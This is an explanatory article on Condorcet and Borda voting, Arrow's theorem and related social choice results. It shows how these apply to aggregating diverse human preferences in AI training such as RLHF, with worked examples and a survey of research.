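# Condorcet voting and social choice as models for combining human values in AI

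## Condorcet winners, majority cycles and voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision. It began in eighteenth-century France with the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794) and Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), who disagreed about how to count votes among more than two options. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about all such procedures. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use the theory to study elections, committees and public policy. AI researchers have borrowed it because the people an AI system serves or affects disagree about what it should do, while its developers usually train it towards one objective.

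An AI system's objective is a function that scores each thing the system might do, with higher scores for better actions. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters so that its behaviour scores higher. The objective is easy to write down for a chess program, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about medicine or politics. Developers of language models therefore learn an objective from human judgments, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a learned function that tends to score the preferred answers above the rejected ones. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well on the reward model. When annotators disagree, the developers still pool their picks to produce a single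 score for each output, so fitting the reward model acts, whether or not anyone thinks of it that way, as a voting rule.

### Majorities and points

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or objective. Its input is a profile, the full list of everyone's preferences. In the standard setting, each person ranks the options from best to worst but doesn't indicate how strongly they prefer one to another.

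With two options there is little to argue about. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The trouble starts at three options. Suppose five people rank three possible answers, A, B and C:

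| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A over B over C |
| 2 | B over C over A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 head to head. An option that beats every other option by majority in this way is a Condorcet winner, and a profile can have at most one. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists is a Condorcet method. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) also defines a weak Condorcet winner, which beats or ties with every other option, and a profile can have several of those.

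The Borda count elects B from the same five rankings. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so with three options a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0. A gets 6 points (three firsts), B gets 7 (two firsts and three seconds) and C gets 2.

An option's Borda score is also the number of votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests, as a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates. B's total of 7 comes from 2 votes against A and 5 against C. Condorcet considered only who wins each contest, but the Borda score also reflects the margin, and B's 5 to 0 win over C puts it ahead of A. A supporter of B can say that nobody ranks B last, while two people in five rank A last. A supporter of A can answer that C should not affect the choice between A and B. If the two people who like B best swap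 their lower choices, so that they rank B over A over C, the Borda scores become A 8, B 7, C 0. A now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B.

The dispute goes back to Borda, who published his count in 1781, and Condorcet, who argued for pairwise majorities in a 1785 essay. That essay also contains Condorcet's jury theorem, a separate result about when majorities get a matter of fact right. The medieval writer Ramon Llull had already proposed one of the two voting rules, but historians disagree about which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice credits him with pairwise majority voting, while its entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits him with the Borda count. When critics pointed out that voters could gain under the Borda count by lying about their rankings, Borda reportedly replied that he had intended his scheme for honest people.

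Condorcet's best argument against Borda was a profile of 81 voters ranking three options. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Condorcet showed that changing the scale of points does not solve the problem. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and the two have equally many last places, so B stays ahead of A under any scale that gives more points for first place than for second.

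### When majorities go round in a circle

Condorcet also found the weak point of his own proposal. Take twelve people and three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c |
| 3 | b over c over a |
| 5 | c over a over b |

The first and last groups prefer a to b, so a beats b by 9 to 3. The first two groups prefer b to c, so b beats c by 7 to 5. The last two prefer c to a, so c beats a by 8 to 4. This is a majority cycle, in which no option beats both of the others. Each of the twelve people has a coherent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The Borda count does not settle the choice either, since a and c tie on 13 points, with b on 10.

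Some profiles cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as answers running from very cautious to very frank, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters a Condorcet winner always exists, and that it is the median voter's favourite. The five-person profile fits this pattern with the options in the order A, B, C. Three of the five people have A as their favourite, so the median favourite is A. The twelve-person profile doesn't fit any line, because the middle option would never come last in anyone's ranking, and each of a, b and c comes last for somebody.

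The probability of a cycle depends heavily on what one assumes about voters. If every possible profile is equally likely, the share of profiles with cycles grows with the number of voters and options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that cycles should then be probable in large electorates, but that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer. Cycles seem to be rare in large public elections, where opinion often falls roughly along one dimension, but this is weak evidence about other subjects of disagreement. For example, people who compare answers for accuracy, tone, brevity and moral content at once have no single dimension along which to order them.

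### Four ways to resolve a cycle

All Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, but they handle majority cycles differently. Four of these methods come up often in work on AI.

Copeland's rule is the simplest. It scores each option by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it, and the option with the highest score wins. In the twelve-person profile, every option has one win and one loss, so all three tie and another rule must break the tie. This happens in every three-option cycle, because Copeland's rule ignores the sizes of the majorities.

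Ranked pairs uses the sizes. List the majorities from strongest to weakest and go down the list, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the twelve-person profile:

1. Accept a over b (9 to 3).
2. Accept c over a (8 to 4).
3. Skip b over c (7 to 5), because c is already above a and a above b.

The result is c, then a, then b.

Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines it using paths, which are chains of options that lead from one option to another. Each link in a path has a strength, for instance the number of people who prefer the option at its start to the option at its end. A path is as strong as its weakest link. The method compares two options by finding the strongest path in each direction, and it ranks the option with the stronger outgoing path above the other.

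The direct link from c to a has strength 8. The direct link from a to c has strength 4, but the path through b has links of 9 and 7, so its strength is 7. Option c therefore ranks above a, by 8 to 7. The strongest path from c to b goes through a, with links of 8 and 9, so its strength is 8. The strongest path from b to c is the direct link of 7, so c also ranks above b. The strongest path from a to b has strength 9, while the strongest path from b to a goes through c and has strength 7, so a ranks above b. The ranking is again c, a, b. The calculation stays manageable for long lists of options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to the ranking of AI agents, gives a procedure whose running time grows with the cube of the number of options.

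Kemeny's rule considers whole rankings. Score every possible ranking by going through its pairs of options, counting for each pair the people who agree with the order given, and adding up. The ranking with the highest total wins. Three options allow six rankings:

| Ranking | Agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 8 + 5 + 9 | 22 |
| a, b, c | 9 + 4 + 7 | 20 |
| a, c, b | 4 + 9 + 5 | 18 |
| b, c, a | 7 + 3 + 8 | 18 |
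| c, b, a | 5 + 8 + 3 | 16 |
| b, a, c | 3 + 7 + 4 | 14 |

Kemeny's rule therefore also gives c, a, b. Its drawback is the number of possible rankings, which already exceeds 3.6 million for ten options. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

It is no accident that ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny agree here. With three options in a cycle and no equal majorities, each of them in effect overrides the narrowest majority, which in this case is the 7 to 5 for b over c. With four options they can part ways. Suppose 42 people's rankings of w, x, y and z produce these results:

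| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| z beats y | 27 to 15 |
| w beats x | 26 to 16 |
| x beats y | 25 to 17 |
| y beats w | 24 to 18 |
| w beats z | 23 to 19 |
| x beats z | 22 to 20 |

Four Condorcet methods give different results when applied to the same table of majorities. Ranked pairs accepts every majority except y over w, which would close a cycle with w over x and x over y, and w wins. Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking, because reversing that one majority breaks every cycle while overriding the fewest votes. Copeland's rule leaves w and x tied with two wins each. Schulze's method elects z, even though z loses two of its three contests. The path from z through y to w has strength 24, while the best path from w back to z has strength 23, and z beats x and y by the same kind of comparison.

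Specialists have not settled which Condorcet method to prefer. Felsenthal (2010) reviewed 17 voting procedures and judged Copeland's and Kemeny's the most desirable. Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, names ranked pairs and Schulze as the main Condorcet methods that also withstand clones, which are near-identical options that voters rank next to each other. Schulze's method is the most widely used by its inventor's count, which lists more than 200 organisations with over four million members as of October 2026. Schulze also lists Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground in a group, among the software that uses his method. Garrabrant adds that the choice between Condorcet methods does not matter very much, because a Condorcet winner often exists and they all elect it when it does. That is a fair point for elections with few candidates, but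 it is less reassuring for an AI system that chooses among a great many possible outputs.

### Whether the Condorcet winner should win

The mathematician Donald Saari has made the most serious case against electing the Condorcet winner, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting methods explains it using Condorcet's own example of 81 voters. Thirty of them are split evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a symmetrical cycle that gives no reason to favour any option. Another three voters form a smaller symmetrical cycle running the other way. Saari proposes treating the votes within each group as cancelling out. The remaining 48 voters all put C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. On this view, A beats B by one vote among all 81 voters only because the count includes voters whose opinions should have cancelled out.

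The argument is strong because it points to a weakness that all Condorcet methods share. Suppose two people rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. By symmetry, these six produce a three-way tie. In a separate group of three, two people rank B over A over C and one ranks A over B over C, so B wins. When all nine vote together, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4. B therefore wins in one group and ties for first in the other, but loses when they are combined. Voting theorists call a rule consistent if this can never happen, and no Condorcet method is consistent. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved a closely related result about turnout. With four or more options, every Condorcet method can produce cases in which some voters would get a result they prefer by staying at home.

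According to Garrabrant, most voting theorists accept this drawback and keep the Condorcet requirement. Both positions are defensible. The two sides disagree about whether a symmetrical cycle provides no evidence, as Saari holds, or consists of real majorities that count like any others. Garrabrant prefers to avoid the dilemma by using maximal lotteries, which choose partly at random.

### Arrow's theorem

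Condorcet, Borda and their successors examined one rule at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might satisfy and asked which rules satisfy them all. He considered rules that take a ranking from each person, ties allowed, and return a collective comparison of the options. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as standard, the conditions are these:

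- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair of options in every profile.
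- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is the same in both.

Arrow's theorem states that, for a finite group of people and more than two options, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

The theorem concerns only rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The theorem does not determine whether an AI system has to work under the same restriction, or under any of the five conditions.

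Each of the rules above violates at least one condition on the list. Comparing options by pairwise majority meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails whenever there is a cycle. The Borda count always returns a ranking but violates independence, as the five-person profile showed when two people moved C and the winner changed from B to A. The four Condorcet methods also violate independence. In the twelve-person profile, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all place c above b, and Copeland's rule ties them. If all twelve people move a to the bottom of their rankings and keep b and c in the same order, the cycle disappears. Option b still beats c by 7 to 5, both beat a, and all four methods now put b first.

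## How an election is mapped onto an AI system

An election has voters, ballots, options, a rule and an outcome. To describe an AI system as an election, we have to say what corresponds to each part. The table compares an ordinary election with RLHF, then lists other choices researchers have made for each part.

| Part | Ordinary election | RLHF | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Citizens | Annotators | Citizens' panels, predicted models of people, moral theories |
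| Ballots | Rankings or a single cross | Picks between two answers | Ratings, written comments, rankings weighted by confidence |
| Options | Candidates | Answers to a request | Written principles, whole policies |
| Rule | Plurality, Borda, a Condorcet method | Fitting one reward model to all the picks | An explicit voting rule, added before or after training |
| Outcome | A winner | A score for every possible answer, and a system trained on it | One policy, a list of principles, a lottery over answers |

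The voters in RLHF are the annotators. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, calls them "reinforcers" and has them vote on the courses of behaviour a system might follow. The voting rule is harder to see because nobody counts votes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, locate it in the loss function, which measures how badly the reward model predicts the annotators' picks and which developers minimise in training. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, report that under some conditions an unrestricted reward model ranks options by Borda count, a familiar voting rule.

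The options in the election can be general principles rather than single answers. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and people can vote on which principles to include. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the principles could also be the voters. Each principle would rank the possible answers, and a voting rule would combine the rankings.

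### Moral theories as voters

The philosopher William MacAskill had already proposed in 2016 that someone unsure which moral theory is true can treat choosing an action as an election in which the voters are moral theories rather than people. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) develops the proposal. Each theory votes by ranking the available actions, and its number of votes is proportional to the person's credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true.

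In one of their examples, a judge is confident that the accused is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot, and kill people, if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit:

| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | A form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | A form of common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | A duty-based theory | Acquit, retrial, convict |

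If the judge followed only her favourite theory, she would convict an innocent man. A retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest Borda score.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord nevertheless reject Condorcet methods for this purpose. Becoming more confident in a theory is like adding voters who agree with it, and under a Condorcet method those extra votes can lead to an action that the theory ranks lower. This defect is closely related to the one Moulin proved about turnout, and it matters more here because people often revise their credences. The three philosophers therefore recommend a Borda count weighted by credence for theories that only rank actions. If the theories measure on a common scale how much better one action is than another, they prefer to add up the amounts.

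Other philosophers dispute the choice of rule. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule based on pairwise defeats that he says mostly escapes MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda count can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory under consideration. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. An option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the delegates' votes.

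### Voting on whole policies

A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes in every situation it could face, and an election among policies has an enormous number of candidates. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) ran simulations of an inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident state, so there are 243 possible situations, with six possible actions in each. The number of policies that assign one fixed action to each situation has 190 digits. If the inspector may also choose at random, there are infinitely many policies.

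Alamdari and colleagues replace counting with volume. They represent each policy by a list of numbers that records how often the system would take each action in each situation in the long run. All the possible lists together form a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. What a policy earns for a given person is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list, so all the policies that this person likes less lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The share of the volume on that side serves as the policy's rank. If O is the polytope, R the person's rewards and J(π) what policy π earns for that person, then

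rank of π = volume of {x in O : x·R ≤ J(π)} ÷ volume of O.

The Borda winner is the policy whose ranks, added up over all the people, come to the most.

In a simple example, an AI system faces one situation with three possible actions, and three people each care only about how often it takes their favourite action, which is different for each person. A policy is a split among the actions, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the possible splits form a triangle. Each person prefers the even split to 5/9 of the triangle, which gives it a Borda total of 5/3. Dividing the time equally between two actions gives 3/4 + 3/4 + 0, or 3/2, and always taking the same action gives 1. The even split has the highest total of all possible splits, so it is the Borda winner.

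Majorities between policies are just as easy to define, because each person votes for whichever of the two earns them more. But there is no Condorcet winner here, because every policy loses to some other policy. Taking the share of anyone who has one and dividing it between the other two people produces a split that those two prefer.

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt approval voting. They count a person as approving a policy if, by that person's preferences, it beats at least a chosen share of the policy space, measured by volume. They prove that some policy always beats at least 1/e of that volume (about 37%) for everyone at once, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. When the chosen share is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard.

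The reason for voting on policies instead of adding up rewards is that rewards inferred from people's behaviour have no common scale. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's ranking of policies unchanged but doubles their weight in a sum. In simulations with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the policy with the highest total reward had a Gini index of 0.44 and the Borda policy had one of 0.02, where 0 means that everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst outcomes. However, the simulation drew each person's scale at random, so a method that ignores scales was bound to look fairer. If one person really did lose four times as much as another from an incident, a rule that ignored the difference would leave out something important.

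A language model has a very large number of possible behaviours, so Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compress each model into one short list of numbers called its impact. They assume that a model in use faces a stream of choices between two actions, with every action described by the same set of features. For each choice, they subtract one half from the model's probability of taking the first action and multiply the result by the difference in features between the two actions. The model's impact is the average of these products over all the choices.

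They also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. A person's gain from the model over tossing a coin at every choice is then the same weighted sum applied to the impact. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if their internal parameters differ, so voters need only choose among impacts. The possible impacts again form a polytope, and a planner can impose conditions on it, for instance that nobody does worse than under coin tossing. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider putting each choice to a separate vote. They prove that this method is strategyproof (nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) if extra support for an action never makes the model less likely to take it.

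By the same mathematics, the voting rule inside RLHF can also be described as a lottery over annotators. When the questions in training match those in use, the trained model has the same impact as a procedure that picks one annotator at random for each question and copies that person's choice. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns how a reward model ranks answers, because the lottery describes a model that takes each action with the probability its scores imply. A system trained hard towards the top-scoring answer would behave differently.

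Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to 2,387 annotators' preferences about language-model answers. Some annotators did worse than they would have from a coin toss, both under RLHF and under the model with the highest total welfare. Setting a minimum welfare level for each person kept anyone from falling below it but reduced average welfare. These results depend on describing each answer by only 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that this is enough in practice. The method also requires a good estimate of what users will ask.

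### The case for the mapping, and its gaps

Conitzer and colleagues make the general case for treating alignment as a problem of social choice. Their position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and its twelve authors include voting theorists, philosophers and AI researchers. They note that developers already decide whom to ask, what criteria people should judge by, and how to combine the judgments. Developers who improvise these decisions may marginalise whole groups of people and repeat mistakes that voting theorists have understood for decades. Conitzer and colleagues expect a more principled approach to be fairer, to give more accurate feedback on questions of truth, and to win wider acceptance, but the paper reports no experiments to test these predictions. They acknowledge the worry that pooled opinions may be cyclical or contradictory, and reply that social choice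 theory also supplies the tools for dealing with this.

One proposal is to make the voting rule explicit. Several people would rank the same set of answers, a voting rule would combine their rankings into one, and the reward model would learn from the combined ranking. Developers could then choose the rule deliberately, but each set of answers would need several annotators instead of one.

They also identify a property that may matter more for chatbots than for elections. Splitting an option into near-identical versions, called clones, should not affect whether it wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters divide evenly between the floors and the option with the most first-place votes wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Restaurants rarely come in near-identical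 pairs, but a language model produces near-identical answers all the time, so a rule whose result clones can change is a poor choice for combining judgments about its outputs.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines where the analogy between elections and RLHF fails. Voters in a textbook election rank a fixed, finite list of candidates, but RLHF annotators see only a small sample from an unlimited space of requests and answers. Each annotator sees a different part of it, and the annotators may not represent the population. An election also ends with a winner or a short list, while RLHF has to score any answer to any request, including those that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that must also rate every future candidate.

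The two fields therefore judge success differently. Voting theorists check whether a rule satisfies conditions such as Arrow's, or measure how much utility its choice loses. Machine-learning researchers check how well the reward model predicts judgments it was not trained on. RLHF both extends known preferences to new outputs and aggregates the preferences of people who disagree. Dai and Fleisig separate these two problems and argue that research on RLHF has dealt almost entirely with the first.

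Some conditions from voting theory, such as the requirement that a rule produce no ties, have no clear meaning once the goal is to score everything. Others need rewriting, which is easy to get wrong. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet requirement requires the reward model to score one answer above another when the average strength of preference across the population favours it by some margin. They say that this average captures the idea of majority preference, but it can favour the answer that the minority prefers. If three people out of five prefer answer A by 0.1 each and two prefer answer B by 1 each, A wins the vote but the average favours B, so their condition is about utility rather than majorities.

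Unlike elections, AI systems need not produce one result for everybody. A country can have only one president at a time, but a developer can offer several models or let one model adapt to each user. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner group that splits between two restaurants. They warn that separate systems might divide people unnecessarily or conflict with each other. They also caution that some decisions, such as those of a national government, affect everyone whichever system makes them.

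### Judges of a fact, or people who want different things

How a voting rule should treat disagreement depends on what the votes express. Annotators who pick the more accurate of two answers about a drug dose are judging a fact, so if they disagree, some of them are wrong. Annotators who choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one may want different things without any of them being mistaken.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical argument for majority rule when voters are judging a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest jury theorem. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. In its usual form, it assumes that voters err independently and all have the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the number of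 voters, taking odd numbers to avoid ties, and approaches certainty.

Suppose each voter is independently right with probability 0.6. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which rises to about 0.98 with 101 voters. The effect reverses if voters are worse than chance. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

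The theorem fails when voters share the same errors. Dai and Fleisig mention that people's judgments can favour long answers and flattering ones. For example, each annotator might be right 90% of the time on two fifths of the comparisons, but only 40% of the time on the other three fifths, where the wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident. An annotator's overall accuracy is still 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, as before. But a majority of three is now also right 60% of the time, no better than one annotator. A majority of 101 does worse than one annotator, with an accuracy of only about 41%, because it is almost always right on the easy comparisons and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

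*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that voters need not be fully independent. As a group grows, a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters, which measures how much they tend to be right or wrong together, becomes small. In the example, the average covariance stays the same however many annotators take part, because the misleading answers mislead everyone. More annotators with the same habits would not help, though people with different habits might.

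According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet ran into majority cycles when he hoped to extend his method to three or more options. The meaning of a cycle also depends on what the votes express. If the twelve people in the earlier example were judging which of a, b and c is really best, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong, and it makes sense to discard the narrowest, the 7 to 5 for b over c, as the weakest evidence. But if the twelve want different things, the seven who prefer b to c have made no error, and the rule overrides them only because every possible winner leaves some majority dissatisfied.

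Standard reward learning treats annotators as judges. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, RLHF assumes that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it, apart from random noise. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

probability of preferring A to B = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

If 60% of the picks favour A over B, and no other comparisons affect the fit, the model gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether all the annotators slightly prefer A and pick inconsistently, or 60% of them always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. The scores do not distinguish noise from disagreement, and if the developers have discarded the record of who made which pick, they may be unable to recover the difference.

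Dai and Fleisig dispute the assumption. They accept that it is reasonable where annotators do not meaningfully disagree, but cite evidence that disagreement is widespread. Conitzer and colleagues also object that when RLHF data come from diverse people, RLHF aggregates their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. Alamdari and colleagues, like Wojtowicz and colleagues, avoid the assumption by giving each person a separate reward or utility function.

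Neither view of voters fits every question. Conitzer and colleagues rely on both, treating voters as judges in their prediction about accuracy and as people with competing claims in their concern for fairness. Dai and Fleisig contrast the best way to explain a maths problem with the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory. They cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that the Borda count often works well but that central moral decisions may call for majority rule. Developers who followed this advice would have to sort their comparisons by subject before pooling them, and decide which disagreements are about facts. That decision can be controversial, because people who lose a moral argument may find that the developers have classed their view as an error.

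## Arrow's theorem as an argument about AI objectives

When people want different things and nobody is mistaken, a voting rule has no errors to filter out, and what matters is whether it treats people fairly. Several writers on AI have asked whether Arrow's theorem rules that out. For a system with at least three possible actions, Arrow's five conditions and his restriction to rankings become the six premises of an argument:

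1. The people whom the system serves could have any preferences among its possible actions.
2. All the system learns about these people is how each of them ranks the actions.
3. If everyone prefers one action to another, the system's objective should put it higher.
4. The objective should not follow one person regardless of what the others want.
5. Its ranking of two actions should depend only on how people rank those two.
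6. It should rank all the actions, without cycles.

No aggregation rule satisfies all six conditions, so according to this argument no objective can be fair. Arrow's proof is undisputed, but it is still an open question which of the conditions an AI system has to meet and what would be lost by dropping one.

### Who has made the argument

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought more. Arrow's theorem was applied early on to this proposal, known as CEV. In a LessWrong post, *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser (as lukeprog, 2011) asked what such an AI should do if people still disagreed after that thought. He wanted it to have no dictator, decide the same way every time, respect unanimity and satisfy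 independence of irrelevant alternatives. On his reading, Arrow's theorem allows this only if the AI knows how strongly people prefer one thing to another. He believed that neuroscience had shown this to be possible, so he raised the theorem mainly to set it aside. An anonymous LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), replied that strength of preference does not help, and that Arrow's theorem may be one of the strongest objections to CEV.

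Mishra makes the boldest claims. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* he concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train an AI system democratically. From a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, he concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. His main illustration has three courses of behaviour and three groups of annotators:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
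| 30% | 1 over 2 over 3 |
| 45% | 2 over 3 over 1 |
| 25% | 3 over 1 over 2 |

If only first places count, option 2 wins with 45%. If option 3 is eliminated for having the fewest first places and its supporters' votes go to option 1, option 1 wins by 55 to 45. Mishra's text swaps the winners under these two rules. The preferences also form a majority cycle, since option 1 beats option 2 by 55 to 45, option 2 beats option 3 by 75 to 25, and option 3 beats option 1 by 70 to 30. The example shows that the winner can depend on the rule, which is enough to support Mishra's recommendation that developers publish the rule they use. But neither the example nor Arrow's theorem shows that all rules are equally bad.

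Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also reaches a strong conclusion, but he does not rely on Arrow. He thinks that the theorem may not bind AI systems, because it depends on treating people's preferences as incomparable. His case rests on population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well off they are. There a cycle can arise within one person's moral views:

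- Begin with a small population of very happy people, all equally well off. Make them happier still, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse.
- Now give everyone the same level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people. If enough people were added, this seems at least as good, because it is equal.
- Raise everyone's welfare a little. This is better.
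- The result is a huge population whose lives are still barely worth living, and the small, very happy population seems at least as good as that.

Each judgment looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle. A better voting rule would not help, because the cycle does not come from disagreement between people. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome.

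*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a more modest claim, listing impossibility theorems, along with minority protection and strategic reporting, among the concepts that help to analyse whose preferences RLHF serves.

### How varied preferences are

Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions leaves out unrestricted domain, but the theorem fails without it. Arrow included the condition because people choose a rule before they know what preferences it will have to combine. The same is true of RLHF, where developers settle the training procedure before annotators compare any answers. The condition is demanding, because even with three people and three options, each person has 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed, and the rule must handle all 2,197 combinations of rankings. However, proofs of the theorem typically need every combination for only three of the options, so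 excluding a few odd preferences does not avoid the result.

Majority voting can avoid Arrow's impossibility result when people's preferences are single-peaked, as in Black's median result. This means that the options lie along a shared line and each person likes them less as they move away from that person's favourite point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to handle every possible set of preferences, as long as the preferences that could arise are varied enough that no one person is always the median. Preferences might well be single-peaked if developers asked people only how cautious a medical assistant should be.

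With an even number of people, ties can make the result fail. Suppose one person ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A, which is single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both people prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin's remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with fixed preferences along the same line. This makes the number of voters odd, but whoever chooses the phantom's preferences decides the ties.

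The median result also does not extend to options that differ in more than one respect. As a partial substitute, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, the average voter's favourite remains unbeaten if a challenger needs 64% of the votes to win. In the earlier twelve-person cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a 64% rule leaves c unbeaten, because b's majority of 7 to 5 over c is only 58%. However, the rule then does not decide between b and c.

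Deliberation may also make preferences single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Miller's argument that it can, and empirical work by Christian List and colleagues suggesting that it sometimes moves preferences in that direction. CEV would involve far more reflection than any citizens' panel could manage, but nobody knows whether that reflection would also make preferences single-peaked. Muehlhauser expected extrapolation to make people's beliefs converge more than their values. It would be rash to assume that cycles cannot occur for a general-purpose assistant.

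### Unanimity and dictators

Sen showed in 1970 that respect for unanimity, which Arrow had thought hardly debatable, can conflict with individual rights. In his example, a prude and a lewd man share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide whether he himself reads the book, the prude's decision ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the lewd man's decision ranks the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the three outcomes form a cycle.

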